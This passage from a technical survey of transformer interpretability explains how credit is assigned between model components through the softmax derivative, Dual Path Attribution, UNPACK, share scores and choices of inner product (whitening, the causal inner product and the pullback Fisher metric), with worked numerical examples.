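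For the softmax we need the derivative of each weight with respect to each score. Raising S_t raises the numerator of a_t and the denominator of every weight. By the quotient rule, a_t changes at the rate a_t(1 − a_t), and every other weight a_s changes at the rate −a_s a_t. Multiplying these rates by the values and adding them up gives the effect on the head's output:

derivative of m_k with respect to S_t = a_t v_t − a_t (the sum of a_s v_s over all s) = a_t (v_t − m_k).

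To first order, a score therefore matters only if its position has some weight and its value differs from what the head already writes. If nearly all the weight is on one token, that token's value is almost equal to m_k, so its bracket is close to zero. Every other token has a weight close to zero. All the derivatives are therefore close to zero, a condition known as saturation.

A two-token example shows how much this matters. The earlier token has value 1 and the current token has value 0, so the head's output equals a, its weight on the earlier token. A predecessor P writes at the current position and affects only the query. It adds an amount s to the earlier token's score, and nothing else contributes to either score, so without P both weights are 0.5. The derivative-based estimate of P's contribution is s · a(1 − a).

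| Score added by P | Head's output | Credit to P from the derivative | Drop in output on removing P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.210 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.071 | 0.482 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.015 | 0.498 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.500 |

The credit peaks when P adds about 1.5 and then falls, while the effect of removing P keeps rising. When P adds 6, the derivative recovers only 3% of the removal effect. A predecessor that completely determines where the head attends can thus receive almost no credit. Freezing the attention weights gives a worse estimate in this example, because P writes nothing that the head copies and so gets zero credit in every row.

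If P's output shrank by 1%, the head in the last row would still attend to the same token, as the derivative predicts. The error appears when we use the same slope to predict the effect of removing the output completely, and it has the opposite sign from the error in the squaring example. Averaging the derivative along a path from 0 to the actual score would give the last column exactly, but would take many more evaluations. The patching method AtP* instead recomputes the softmax.

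The contributions of the three routes also don't add up to the output. With normalisation scales frozen and biases ignored, the value route accounts for the whole of m_k, and the query and key routes each add the sum of a_t (v_t − m_k) S_t. In the second row of the table, the total is 0.88 + 0.21 + 0.21 = 1.30, but the output is only 0.88. Dividing a single output among all three routes therefore requires a rule for weighting them.

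### Dual Path Attribution

*Dual Path Attribution* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the softmax derivative and builds a method for whole models around it. A later version renames both the method and the paper *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. The ICML 2026 entry uses the title *Dual Path Attribution* and has the same four authors and abstract as the paper's first version.

The method scores components by their effect on one token's logit:

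1. Run the model once and store the normalised inputs, attention weights and neuron activations.
2. Take the target token's column of the unembedding and carry this vector backwards through the layers, from the last to the first.
3. At each attention head, send the vector back along all three routes. The value route uses frozen attention weights, and the other two use the derivative a_t (v_t − m_k). Multiply the value route's result by 1/2 and the other two by 1/4 each, then add them to the vector that bypasses the head.
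4. At each gated MLP layer, do the same for the gate and the up-projection, with weights of 1/2 each.
5. Score any component by the dot product of its output with the vector that has arrived at that point in the stream.

Jantsch and colleagues call the values and up-projections the "content" pathway, and the attention scores and gates the "control" pathway. Their main-text formula for the gate omits the factor contributed by the up-projection, but the derivation in their appendix includes it, so an implementation should follow the appendix.

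One backward pass scores every component, for the same reason that one pass through J_k^T gives the shares of every predecessor. Starting the pass from M m_k at a chosen head, instead of from a token's vector, would score that head's own predecessors. On a set of long-context reading-comprehension questions, the method took 129 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B. Patching components one at a time and the forward decomposition by Hong and colleagues each took about 5,400 seconds.

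Jantsch and colleagues tested the rankings by removing growing numbers of the top-ranked heads and neurons, or keeping only those, and recording the probability of the correct answer. Their score is the area under the "keep" curve minus the area under the "remove" curve. It can exceed 100 because the kept components may give the answer a higher probability than the full model does. On factual sentences with Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 123.5, compared with 92.8 for ranking by the size of attention-head activations, 81.4 for a gradient-based estimate of patching effects, and 7.8 for a random ranking.

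Results were less consistent on indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a sentence mentions two people and repeats one of the names, and the model has to complete it with the other name. For example, "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" should continue with "Anna". The method scored lower than the simple activation ranking on Llama 3.1 8B (86.9 to 92.9) and Qwen3 4B (54.9 to 82.5), but much higher on Llama 2 7B (127.2 to 90.9) and Qwen2.5 32B (126.9 to 76.4). Jantsch and colleagues attribute the lower score on Llama 3.1 partly to approximation errors in a highly specialised circuit. They add that their ranking raised the answer's probability with far fewer components than the total score suggests.

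Changing the weights of the three routes shows more directly whether the query and key routes matter. On IOI with Llama 3.1 8B, the standard weights scored 87.7 in this experiment. Putting all the weight on the value route, which amounts to freezing the attention weights, cut the score to 29.1, and leaving out the value route cut it to 54.1. So the softmax derivative carries useful information in a real model despite saturation, presumably because many heads spread their attention over several tokens. With the value route fixed at 1/2, the best split gave 0.4 to the key route and 0.1 to the query route, and scored 102.0.

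The rankings also agree reasonably well with interventions. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 IOI prompts, the correlation with exact activation patching was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, which Jantsch and colleagues attribute to the roughly 900 heads with negligible effects, whose order is mostly noise.

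The method still loses credit when a head saturates. The query and key routes then carry almost nothing, but the value route keeps its weight of 1/2, so about half of what should pass through the head disappears. In the example with P adding 6, the three routes together return 0.51 of an output of 0.998, and P's part of that is 0.004. Jantsch and colleagues report a loss of about 2.3% per layer and call it small, but it accumulates. By the time the vector reaches the input, the normalised gap between the summed scores and the target logit is 0.73, against 1.01 for gradient × input. The softmax rule comes from AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write that the soundness of this family of methods in modern transformers is largely under-examined.

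Jantsch and colleagues stop at the logits, before the model's final softmax turns them into probabilities, because that softmax saturates when the model is confident about the next token, and its derivative vanishes. They argue that the value route inside attention offers a linear way around the attention softmax. That route carries the credit for what a head copies, but P's credit has to pass through the softmax.

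The method holds normalisation scales fixed throughout. It also holds the attention weights fixed on the value route, the keys and values fixed on the query route, and the query and values fixed on the key route. It therefore misses effects that require two of these quantities to change together, and Jantsch and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate where components interact strongly.

### Dividing the scores instead of differentiating them

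*Every Component is a Lookup* handles the softmax differently. It treats attention heads and MLP layers as the same kind of operation, in which each computes scores, turns them into selection strengths, and sums values weighted by those strengths. The items selected are source positions in a head and neurons in an MLP layer, where each neuron writes a fixed vector when active. The method, called UNPACK, needs one forward pass and no gradients. It first credits each component with its direct effect on the target logit, then works backwards in two stages.

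Stage 1 divides a component's credit among its entries. Each entry's portion depends on its selection strength and on how far its value points along a reference direction. At the output, that direction is the target token's column of the unembedding minus the average column over the vocabulary. At earlier layers, it is the vector that the MLP or attention layer wrote, which makes Stage 1 similar to the share.

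Stage 2 passes each entry's credit to the modules that built it. An MLP neuron's credit goes to the modules that contributed to its input. The credit for a source position s in a head splits into equal thirds for the query, key and value. The query third goes to the modules that wrote at the current position and the key third to those that wrote at s, each divided in proportion to the modules' parts of the score S_s. The value third also goes to the modules that wrote at s, according to how much of the value each supplied. Both stages then repeat for each of these modules until all the credit has reached the embeddings.

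Because Stage 2 divides the score itself, saturation can't reduce the credit. In the two-token example, P supplies the earlier token's entire score, so it gets a third of the head's credit in every row of the table. It would still get a third if it added only 0.01 to the score, even though removing it would then change the output by only 0.0025. Stage 2 gives a module credit for supplying the score, whether or not the score makes any difference. For example, a module that added the same amount to every position's score would still get credit, even though it would leave the attention weights unchanged.

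Dividing signed quantities in proportion also becomes unstable when they nearly cancel, because their sum, the denominator, approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the denominator at or above 80% of the sum of the absolute values. When this minimum applies, the parts no longer add up to the whole. On 15 short texts, removing the minimum reduced their ranking of input tokens to chance level, while any minimum from 20% upwards worked.

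The most relevant test uses the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had mapped by patching one connection at a time. "Name mover" heads copy a name to the end of the sentence, and "S-inhibition" heads change the name movers' queries to steer their attention away from the repeated name. Chen and colleagues started the recursion at the name movers on 100 prompts and ranked the earlier heads by the credit they received. S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 on the query route, where they appeared every time, compared with 10 on the key route. The method also recovered the dependence of induction heads on previous-token heads, which had a median rank of 3 on the key route. With frozen attention weights, neither connection would receive any credit through the route it uses.

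These ranks leave out the heads in the first layer. Including them lowers the S-inhibition heads from rank 1 to 3 on the query route and the previous-token heads from rank 3 to 7 on the key route. Summed over all three routes, one first-layer head supplied 13.3% of the name movers' credit, while the strongest S-inhibition head supplied 1.5%. When Chen and colleagues used matched prompts in which no name repeats, the S-inhibition head's share fell to 0.6%, but the first-layer head's was 13.6%. They suggest that first-layer heads act like a bias present on any text. Some of the first-layer head's credit could also come from score contributions that are similar at every position and so cancel in the softmax. Stage 2 doesn't correct for this.

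We therefore need a comparison prompt before we can call a large contribution under this method specific to a task, and one isn't always available. Chen and colleagues had none for a second GPT-2 circuit, which handles phrases like "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". For this circuit, the best-ranked member of each expected group of components was in the top four when they excluded the first layer, but mostly around tenth when they included it.

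Adding the same amount to all of a head's attention scores doesn't change the softmax output, so Chen and colleagues score the direct connection from an earlier component to a head by the standard deviation, across positions, of the component's contributions to those attention scores. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they cut a component's connections to all later heads and recorded how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the summed connection scores and the damage was 0.72 to 0.86. The same test for connections to later MLP layers gave 0.86 to 0.96. Each layer supplied only five components, chosen to cover the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The test also doesn't check any individual pair, because the scores are summed over all later heads.

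UNPACK holds the normalisation scale fixed, takes the selection strengths from the forward pass, and drops bias terms. It holds the query fixed when dividing by keys, and the keys fixed when dividing by the query. Chen and colleagues present its scores as contributions to the computation that took place, which may differ from the effects of an intervention.

Chen and colleagues also traced credit to the input tokens with two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation: AttnLRP, which goes through the softmax, and CP-LRP, which freezes the attention weights. In IOI sentences, the second mention of a name triggers its suppression, so that mention should receive little credit for predicting the name. On an index where 0 means that suppression left the credit unchanged and 1 means that it erased the credit, CP-LRP scored 0.67, AttnLRP 0.89 and UNPACK 1.09. Frozen weights capture much of the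 suppression because they reflect the name movers' reduced attention to the repeated name, but they don't show which module caused it. Chen and colleagues caution that no ground truth exists for this index, so a higher value doesn't show that a method is better.

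## Comparing the predicted contribution with the actual output

Each of these linear maps gives one vector, p_jk, per predecessor. Ranking the predecessors requires turning each vector into a number, and the share does this by comparing p_jk with m_k, the vector the successor actually wrote. We use the ordinary dot product for now, although the choice of inner product can change the result.

### Calculating the share

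With the identity matrix as M, the share becomes

share = (p_jk · m_k) / ‖m_k‖².

In the example with two predecessors and no normalisation, A writes (3, 0), B writes (0, 1), and the successor multiplies their sum by diag(0.2, 1) to write (0.6, 1). The predicted contributions are (0.6, 0) and (0, 1), and the squared length of the output is 0.36 + 1 = 1.36. A's share is 0.36 / 1.36 = 0.26 and B's is 1 / 1.36 = 0.74. A's share is smaller, even though its vector is three times as long as B's, because the successor shrinks A's vector to a fifth of its length.

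The share also equals the length of p_jk divided by the length of m_k, times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) wanted a score sensitive to both relative length and angle, and in *How to Dissect a Muppet* they used this formula to compare what the embedding, attention layers, MLP layers and biases each add to BERT's states. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) applies it to attention, where each term is the value that a head copies from one source position.

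The shares add up to 1 whenever the predicted contributions add up to m_k. The dot product distributes over addition, so the sum of the shares is the dot product of the summed predictions with m_k, divided by ‖m_k‖². If the summed predictions equal m_k, the shares sum to ‖m_k‖² / ‖m_k‖² = 1. The predictions from a frozen linearisation add up to m_k if the module has no biases and the embedding is counted as a contributor.

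If the module has biases, the bias vector c_k has its own share, (c_k · m_k) / ‖m_k‖², and the other shares add up to 1 minus that. Mickus and colleagues found that the bias term in BERT made up as much as 23% of the final output and was the largest of the four terms at layer 11. Their bias term also includes the means that LayerNorm subtracts, so not all of it comes from learned constants.

With a Jacobian, the constant term also contains any part of the output that the slope doesn't reproduce. In *Why bother with geometry?*, Mickus and Vázquez (2023) use the slope of the activation function in translation models and add the remainder to the bias term. A large bias share could then reflect either large biases or a strongly curved activation function. In the extreme case, where a full Jacobian includes a preceding normalisation step, the constant term has a share of 1.

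### Cancellation

A share can be negative or greater than 1, unlike a percentage of a whole. Suppose that two more predecessors, C and D, write (50, 0) and (−50, 0) to the stream in the example. Their outputs cancel, so the stream is still (3, 1) and the successor still writes (0.6, 1). The predicted contributions of C and D are (10, 0) and (−10, 0), so their shares are 6 / 1.36 = 4.41 and −6 / 1.36 = −4.41. A and B keep their shares of 0.26 and 0.74, and the total is still 1.

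A share above 1 means that the predicted contribution extends further in the direction of the output than the output itself, so other contributions must offset the excess. A negative share means that the predicted contribution points against the output. The contributions of C and D cancel, so an analyst who merged them into one node would give that node a share of zero. C therefore counts as the most important predecessor only if it makes sense to consider it separately from D.

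Contributions can also cancel without showing up in the shares. If C writes (50, −6) and D writes (−50, 6), their predicted contributions are (10, −6) and (−10, 6). Both are perpendicular to the actual output, (0.6, 1), so both shares are zero. Yet removing C alone would change the output to (−9.4, 7). The share measures only the part of a contribution that lies along the actual output, so a share of zero doesn't show that a predecessor is unimportant.

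When contributions cancel, the output is short, so the denominator is small and the shares are large. This happens inside attention heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vector points partly against those of later tokens (cosine about −0.2), while the later tokens' value vectors point partly in the same direction as one another (cosine about +0.2). In the head they plot, the output is therefore shortest when the first token gets much of the attention but not all of it.

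In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that six of the eight third-layer heads in a four-layer language model consistently counteract the output of one first-layer head. Together, the six heads removed a median of 91% of that output over 300 text samples. When the researchers stopped the six heads' value vectors from reading the output, 91% of it remained in the residual stream after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% in a normal run.

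Their measure, the projection ratio, has the same form as the share but compares different vectors. It is the dot product of the later heads' output and the earlier head's output, divided by the squared length of the earlier head's output. It gives the fraction of the earlier output that the later heads cancel, whereas the share gives the fraction of the later output that the earlier head accounts for. The share should be positive here, because the six heads write roughly the negative of what they read and a linear map would predict that negative output. A positive share can therefore mean that the successor is deleting the predecessor's output. The negative cosine that Patrawala and colleagues report between neighbouring layers is not a negative share, because it compares m_j with m_k directly.

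Looking at only one side of such a cancellation can be misleading. Given the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", projection onto token scores makes the first-layer head appear to favour "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, and this apparent preference barely changed, so the head wasn't using the prompt to make the prediction.

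### What other scores leave out

The table compares the share with three other scores for A, B and the first version of C and D.

| Predecessor | Predicted contribution | Share | Cosine with output | Length | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0) | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.625 |
| C | (10, 0) | 4.41 | 0.51 | 10 | 0 |
| D | (−10, 0) | −4.41 | −0.51 | 10 | 0 |

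Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of the predicted contribution. A and C have the same cosine, although C's predicted contribution is almost 17 times as long as A's. A predecessor that supplied only a thousandth of the output would still have a cosine of 1 if its contribution pointed in exactly the same direction as the output.

The length of p_jk ignores direction, so it gives C and D ten times the score of B even though they cancel each other. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) scores contributions by length, after splitting the output of an attention layer, including its residual connection and normalisation, into one vector per input token. Ignoring direction loses a lot of information in Llama 3.1 8B, where Cunningham and Muça Cirone tried to predict the share of each source position from only some of its factors.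 For positions after the first, attention weight explained 58% of the variance when multiplied by relative length and 83% when multiplied by cosine. These figures show how the scores differ but not which is better, although ranking tokens by share also did best in their removal tests.

Another option is to score a contribution by how close it is to the output. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) uses the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of two vectors. The table follows the version in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi, 2026). It subtracts the distance between p_jk and m_k from the sum of the absolute values of m_k's entries, sets negative results to zero, and divides by the total over all contributors. This score can't be negative, so it doesn't distinguish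 a predecessor that opposes the output from an irrelevant one. It also penalises overshooting, so a predicted contribution equal to twice the output scores zero. Bouger and colleagues studied a classifier that detects prompt injection (text written to manipulate a language model) and needed to know which of two classes each attention head favoured. They therefore multiplied the distance score by a signed projection onto the difference between the two classes' scores.

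The raw dot product p_jk · m_k reflects both size and direction. For a single output, it ranks predecessors in the same order as the share, because the share divides all their dot products by the same number. It is a problem only when an analyst adds up results from different tokens, because tokens with longer outputs then count for more.

Early work on how layers affect one another also used raw inner products, but compared different vectors. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers*, studied a 16-layer model with ReLU. Each neuron in an MLP layer has a "key", a vector whose inner product with the normalised stream determines how strongly the neuron fires. Because the stream is a sum, they took the inner product of each earlier layer's output with the keys of the active neurons. They ignored normalisation after checking that it made little difference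 to the pattern. They added up the results separately for neurons that raised the log probability of the predicted token and neurons that lowered it, and averaged over 1,000 sentences. All earlier layers had some influence on the MLP layer they plot. Attention layers tended to strengthen the neurons that raised the log probability, and MLP layers tended to weaken or reverse those that lowered it.

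In a post about the paper, Yu (2023) calls the earlier outputs "queries" that activate later neurons. That is a good description, because the inner product with a key measures what the successor reads. But the inner product ignores the vector that each neuron writes, so a predecessor would score highly for activating neurons whose outputs cancel one another. The share avoids this problem by carrying the predecessor's output all the way through the successor before the comparison.

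### Contribution and completeness

The share compares one predecessor's predicted contribution with m_k. A different comparison uses the same vectors to find out whether the linear map accounts for the whole output. Call the sum of all the predicted contributions, including those of the embedding and biases, m̂_k. The relative error of this sum at one token is

relative error = ‖m_k − m̂_k‖ / ‖m_k‖.

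Over many tokens, with m̄_k as the average output, the explained variance is

explained variance = 1 − (the sum of ‖m_k − m̂_k‖²) / (the sum of ‖m_k − m̄_k‖²).

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. It can disagree with relative error. If a later module outputs (10, 1) at half the tokens and (10, −1) at the rest, a map that always predicts (10, 0) has a relative error of about 10% but an explained variance of zero.

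These measures of completeness evaluate the map rather than any earlier module. A frozen linearisation with its bias terms is complete by construction, while a full Jacobian through a normalisation step, without its constant term, has a relative error of 1. The completeness of a fitted matrix has to be measured. Mickus and colleagues fitted a matrix to each MLP layer of BERT, using almost 900,000 tokens, and these matrices left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained.

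A method that satisfies completeness still has to choose how to score the contributions. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) applies integrated gradients to the activation function, so that the contribution vectors add up exactly to its output, and then scores each vector by its length. These lengths generally don't add up to the length of the output.

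Shares can add up to 1 even when the predicted contributions don't add up to the actual output. Suppose the successor writes (0.6, 1) and the predicted contributions add up to (−4.4, 4). The dot product of the two is −2.64 + 4 = 1.36, which is also the squared length of the output, so the shares add up to exactly 1. But the relative error is 5. The error doesn't change the shares because it is at right angles to the output. A study should therefore report relative error or explained variance alongside the shares.

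### Averaging over tokens

Each share describes one successor's output at one token position, and studies usually report averages over thousands of tokens. One way to average is to calculate the share at every token and take the mean. This is the mean of ratios. The other is to add up the numerators and denominators separately and divide once:

ratio of means = (the sum of p_jk · m_k) / (the sum of ‖m_k‖²).

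This is also an average of the shares, but it weights each token by the squared length of the successor's output. The two averages can rank predecessors in opposite orders. For example, suppose the successor's output has squared length 100 at one token and 1 at each of nine others. Predecessor E has a share of 0.9 at the first token and 0.1 at the other nine, while predecessor F has a share of 0.1 at the first and 0.9 at the other nine.

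| Average | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Ratio of means | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The mean of ratios describes the typical token, but it is sensitive to tokens where contributions nearly cancel, which leaves the successor's output close to zero and makes the shares very large. A single share of 400 among 1,000 tokens adds 0.4 to the average. The ratio of means gives those tokens little weight but may mostly describe a few tokens with very large outputs. If the shares sum to 1 at every token, they also sum to 1 after either kind of averaging. Medians are less sensitive to extreme values, but they may not sum to 1.

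The first token of a text often needs separate treatment. Cunningham and Muça Cirone averaged its share over all layers and positions in Llama 3.1 8B, measuring each head's values against the output of the whole attention layer. The first token received 71% of the attention on average but had a mean share of 14%. They list identical figures for the 3B model, which may be a copying error. Because they divide by the whole layer's output, a head that writes little has little effect on the average. If each head were treated as a separate successor, the shares in every head would add up to 1, even when the head writes next to nothing.

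An average can also combine two distinct patterns. The cosine of −0.2 between neighbouring layers is an average over about 100,000 tokens, but the individual values that Patrawala and colleagues plot have a large peak near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, with few in between. In Llama 3.1 8B, the beginning-of-text token never shows the opposing pattern, while a newline shows it in an average of 12 pairs of neighbouring layers. Shares can also vary by token, and positive and negative shares can cancel in the mean, so it's useful to report their distribution or average absolute size as well.

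Averages may reflect the particular trained model more than the text. Mickus and Vázquez trained translation models and tracked the two factors of the share, relative length and cosine, throughout training. The corpus averages were almost the same whether the model searched for its own translation or was given the reference translation. These averages often changed along with translation quality, but the link was generally weaker for individual sentences. The link also varied between three models that differed only in their random seed. For example, the strength of the correlation for the cosine of the bias term ranged from about 0.10 to 0.41.

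### Subtracting the mean output

When a successor's output is nearly the same vector at every token, with only a small part that varies, the share mostly measures which predecessor supplied the constant part. For example, a successor's output might alternate between (10, 1) and (10, −1). If predecessor G's predicted contribution is always (10, 0), and predecessor H's is (0, 1) or (0, −1), matching the part that varies, then G's share is 100 / 101 ≈ 0.99 at every token and H's is 0.01.

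Subtracting the average output, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). After subtracting each predecessor's average predicted contribution as well, G is left with (0, 0) at every token, while H is unchanged. G's share is now 0 and H's is 1. In general, with p̄_jk as the average predicted contribution, the centred share is

centred share = (the sum of (p_jk − p̄_jk) · (m_k − m̄_k)) / (the sum of ‖m_k − m̄_k‖²).

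The ordinary share measures how much of the output each module supplied, while the centred share measures how much of the output's variation from token to token each module accounts for. G is essential to the output, because without it the successor's output would be about a tenth as long at every token, but it is irrelevant to the variation. The centred share is usually more informative for finding out how a model processes particular words, though a study that plans to remove modules should also look at the ordinary share.

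Centred shares still add up to 1 if the contributions, including the bias term, add up to the output at every token. Centring removes biases that are the same at every token, but not the part of c_k that depends on which neurons are active. The result also depends on the texts used to calculate the average. For example, a vector that the successor writes only for code will vary in a set of texts that mixes English prose with code, but will be absent from a set that is all English prose.

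## Choosing the inner product

The share depends on the matrix M that defines the inner product, which so far has been the identity. A different M can change which of two predecessors has the larger share. In the example with A and B, whose predicted contributions are (0.6, 0) and (0, 1), the dot-product shares are 0.26 and 0.74. If M = diag(9, 1), the first coordinate counts nine times as much, so A's numerator becomes 9 × 0.36 = 3.24 while B's stays at 1. The shares are then 3.24 / 4.24 = 0.76 for A and 0.24 for B. A has the larger share whenever the first coordinate's weight exceeds about 2.8 and the second's stays at 1.

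The successor and its linearisation are the same in both cases. M only determines how much each direction of the successor's output counts. We can factor any M as L^T L, so the share under M is the ordinary dot-product share after multiplying every vector by L. Here L is diag(3, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 3.

M can also link coordinates. If its diagonal entries are 1 and its off-diagonal entries are −0.9, A's share is −0.64 and B's is 1.64. Such a matrix would suit a stream whose later modules respond mainly to the difference between the two coordinates, because the contributions of A and B then partly cancel.

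### The dot product and LayerNorm's mean

The dot product needs no data and almost no computation. It gives every direction the same weight, whether or not a later module reads it.

In models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, one direction never matters. Because LayerNorm removes the mean, neither the later modules nor the final readout can detect a number that a module adds equally to every coordinate of the stream. The matrix that ignores this direction is

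M = I − (1/d) 1 1^T,

where d is the width of the stream and 1 is a vector of ones. In practice, one subtracts from each vector the mean of its own entries and then takes dot products as usual. (The centred share is different, because it subtracts an average over tokens.) This costs nothing and is strictly better than the plain dot product for these models, but it removes only one direction out of 768 in GPT-2 small. The correction would be a mistake in Llama models, because RMSNorm leaves the mean in place and later modules can read it.

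### Whitening

Whitening sets M to Σ^−1, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the successor's output over many tokens. It rescales the directions that principal component analysis (PCA) finds so that the output varies equally along all of them. Estimating Σ requires more tokens than the stream has dimensions, preferably many times more. Inverting Σ is quick compared with running the model on that much text.

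But whitening also inflates noise. With Σ^−1 as M, the average squared length of the centred output is d, and each principal direction contributes 1. If a module in a stream of width 4,096 wrote useful output in only 400 directions and slight noise in the rest, the noise would make up 90% of the denominator, and most of the credit assigned to its predecessors would be for matching that noise.

Some directions may have no variance. An attention head with an internal dimension of 128 can write to at most 128 directions of the stream, so the covariance matrix of its output has no inverse. The analyst has to drop the directions without variance or add a small constant to the diagonal. Since whitening gives the most weight to the directions with the least variance, the shares can depend heavily on the cut-off or the constant the analyst chooses.

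A direction with low variance can still matter, because a later module with large weights can respond strongly to a small signal. To find out whether one does, we have to examine the rest of the model instead of the output's statistics.

### Token scores and the causal inner product

The simplest inner product that takes account of the model's prediction uses a single logit direction. Let u be one token's unembedding vector, or the difference between two tokens' vectors, and set M = u u^T. The share reduces to

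share = (u · p_jk) / (u · m_k).

This is direct logit attribution applied to the predicted contribution, and it takes one dot product per predecessor. The scale of the final normalisation cancels, but u must include the normalisation's learned weights. Because M has rank one, the measure excludes any part of the successor's output orthogonal to u, including anything written there for later modules to process. The share also becomes very large when the successor barely affects the chosen logit.

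A broader option starts from the work of Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They wanted an inner product under which unrelated concepts are at right angles. A concept, in their sense, is anything about a word that can change by itself, such as male to female ("king" to "queen") or English to French ("king" to "roi"). Two concepts are "causally separable" if they can vary freely of each other, as these two can. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes every pair of separable concepts orthogonal. They derive a formula in three steps:

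1. Represent each concept by the direction from one word's unembedding vector to the other's.
2. Require the directions of separable concepts to be orthogonal. This gives d(d − 1)/2 conditions, which leaves d of the numbers in M undetermined.
3. Assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its values on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. This ties M to Cov(γ), the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors γ, up to d free positive numbers.

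Setting all the free numbers to 1 gives M = Cov(γ)^−1. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing 1. Computing M requires the unembedding matrix but no text.

It applies to differences between unembedding vectors, though, and a module's output is not one of those. It forms part of the vector that the unembedding multiplies, and the two sides of that product transform in opposite ways. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, we have to multiply the final stream vector by the transposed inverse of A to keep the same token probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this pair of transformations to put tokens and contexts into one shared space. When we convert the causal inner product to the stream's side, the inverse disappears:

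M = Cov(γ).

In this version, the inner product of two stream vectors is the covariance, across the whole vocabulary, of the logits they produce. Using Cov(γ)^−1 on module outputs would give the most weight to the directions that produce the least variation in those logits.

Park and colleagues tested the original formula for the causal inner product on 27 concepts. In LLaMA-2-7B, it made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal, but to their surprise, so did the dot product. The main exception was the contrast between common and rare words, which overlapped with many other concepts under the dot product and much less under the causal inner product. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product made separable concepts nearly orthogonal. They also used it to build a male-to-female vector, and adding this vector to the residual stream after "Long live the" made "queen" the top prediction.

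*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes what the orthogonality shows. After the same whitening step, words for joy were nearly orthogonal to words for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative inner product. Arbitrary categories of words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus" were also nearly orthogonal, as were concepts in an unembedding matrix of random numbers. Whitening pushes all the vocabulary vectors towards right angles with each other, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 1/64 in magnitude.

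This objection seriously weakens the claim that the causal inner product reveals how a model organises concepts. It is a weaker objection to using Cov(γ) to weight module outputs, because the covariance of logits means the same thing whether or not concepts are orthogonal. Cov(γ) has two other weaknesses as a choice of M. It doesn't account for later modules, and Park and colleagues say they don't address intermediate layers. It also counts every token in the vocabulary equally, including the tens of thousands that could not plausibly come next.

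### The pullback Fisher metric

Both weaknesses have a remedy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, weight tokens by their current probabilities and carry the result back through the later layers. Let w_y be the unembedding vector of token y, p_y its probability and w̄ the probability-weighted average of the vectors. Let J be the Jacobian of the final stream vector with respect to the stream at an intermediate layer. Then

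H = the sum over tokens of p_y (w_y − w̄)(w_y − w̄)^T, and G = J^T H J.

H is the Fisher information matrix of the model's output probabilities, and G is called the "pullback Fisher metric". For a small change δ in the stream, ½ δ^T G δ approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If M = G and the successor's output is small, the denominator of the share is therefore about twice the KL divergence that removing that output would cause.

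The logit direction, the causal inner product and the Fisher metric H are closely related. H is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by token probability. If all tokens are equally likely, H equals Cov(γ). If only two tokens are possible, H is a multiple of u u^T, where u is the difference between their unembedding vectors.

To compare them on A and B, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, X, Y and Z, with unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the successor's output goes straight to the readout.

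| Inner product | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Logit of X minus logit of Z | 1 | 0 |
| Logit of X minus logit of Y | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Cov(γ) | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Fisher, with X at 50%, Y at 1% and Z at 49% | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Fisher, with X at 1%, Y at 50% and Z at 49% | 0.002 | 0.998 |

In the fifth row, B gets little credit for raising Y's logit, because Y is so unlikely that the increase hardly changes the prediction. In the last row, A gets little credit for raising X's logit for the same reason.

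Wang and colleagues developed the metric for steering, which means adding a vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour. Their method has to invert G. For models with 8 billion parameters they couldn't write the matrix out, so they approximated it with 50 directions. Shares take much less computation, since they need only the product G m_k. To compute it, one Jacobian-vector product carries m_k forward to the final vector, a pass over the vocabulary multiplies the result by H, and one backward pass returns it to the successor's layer.

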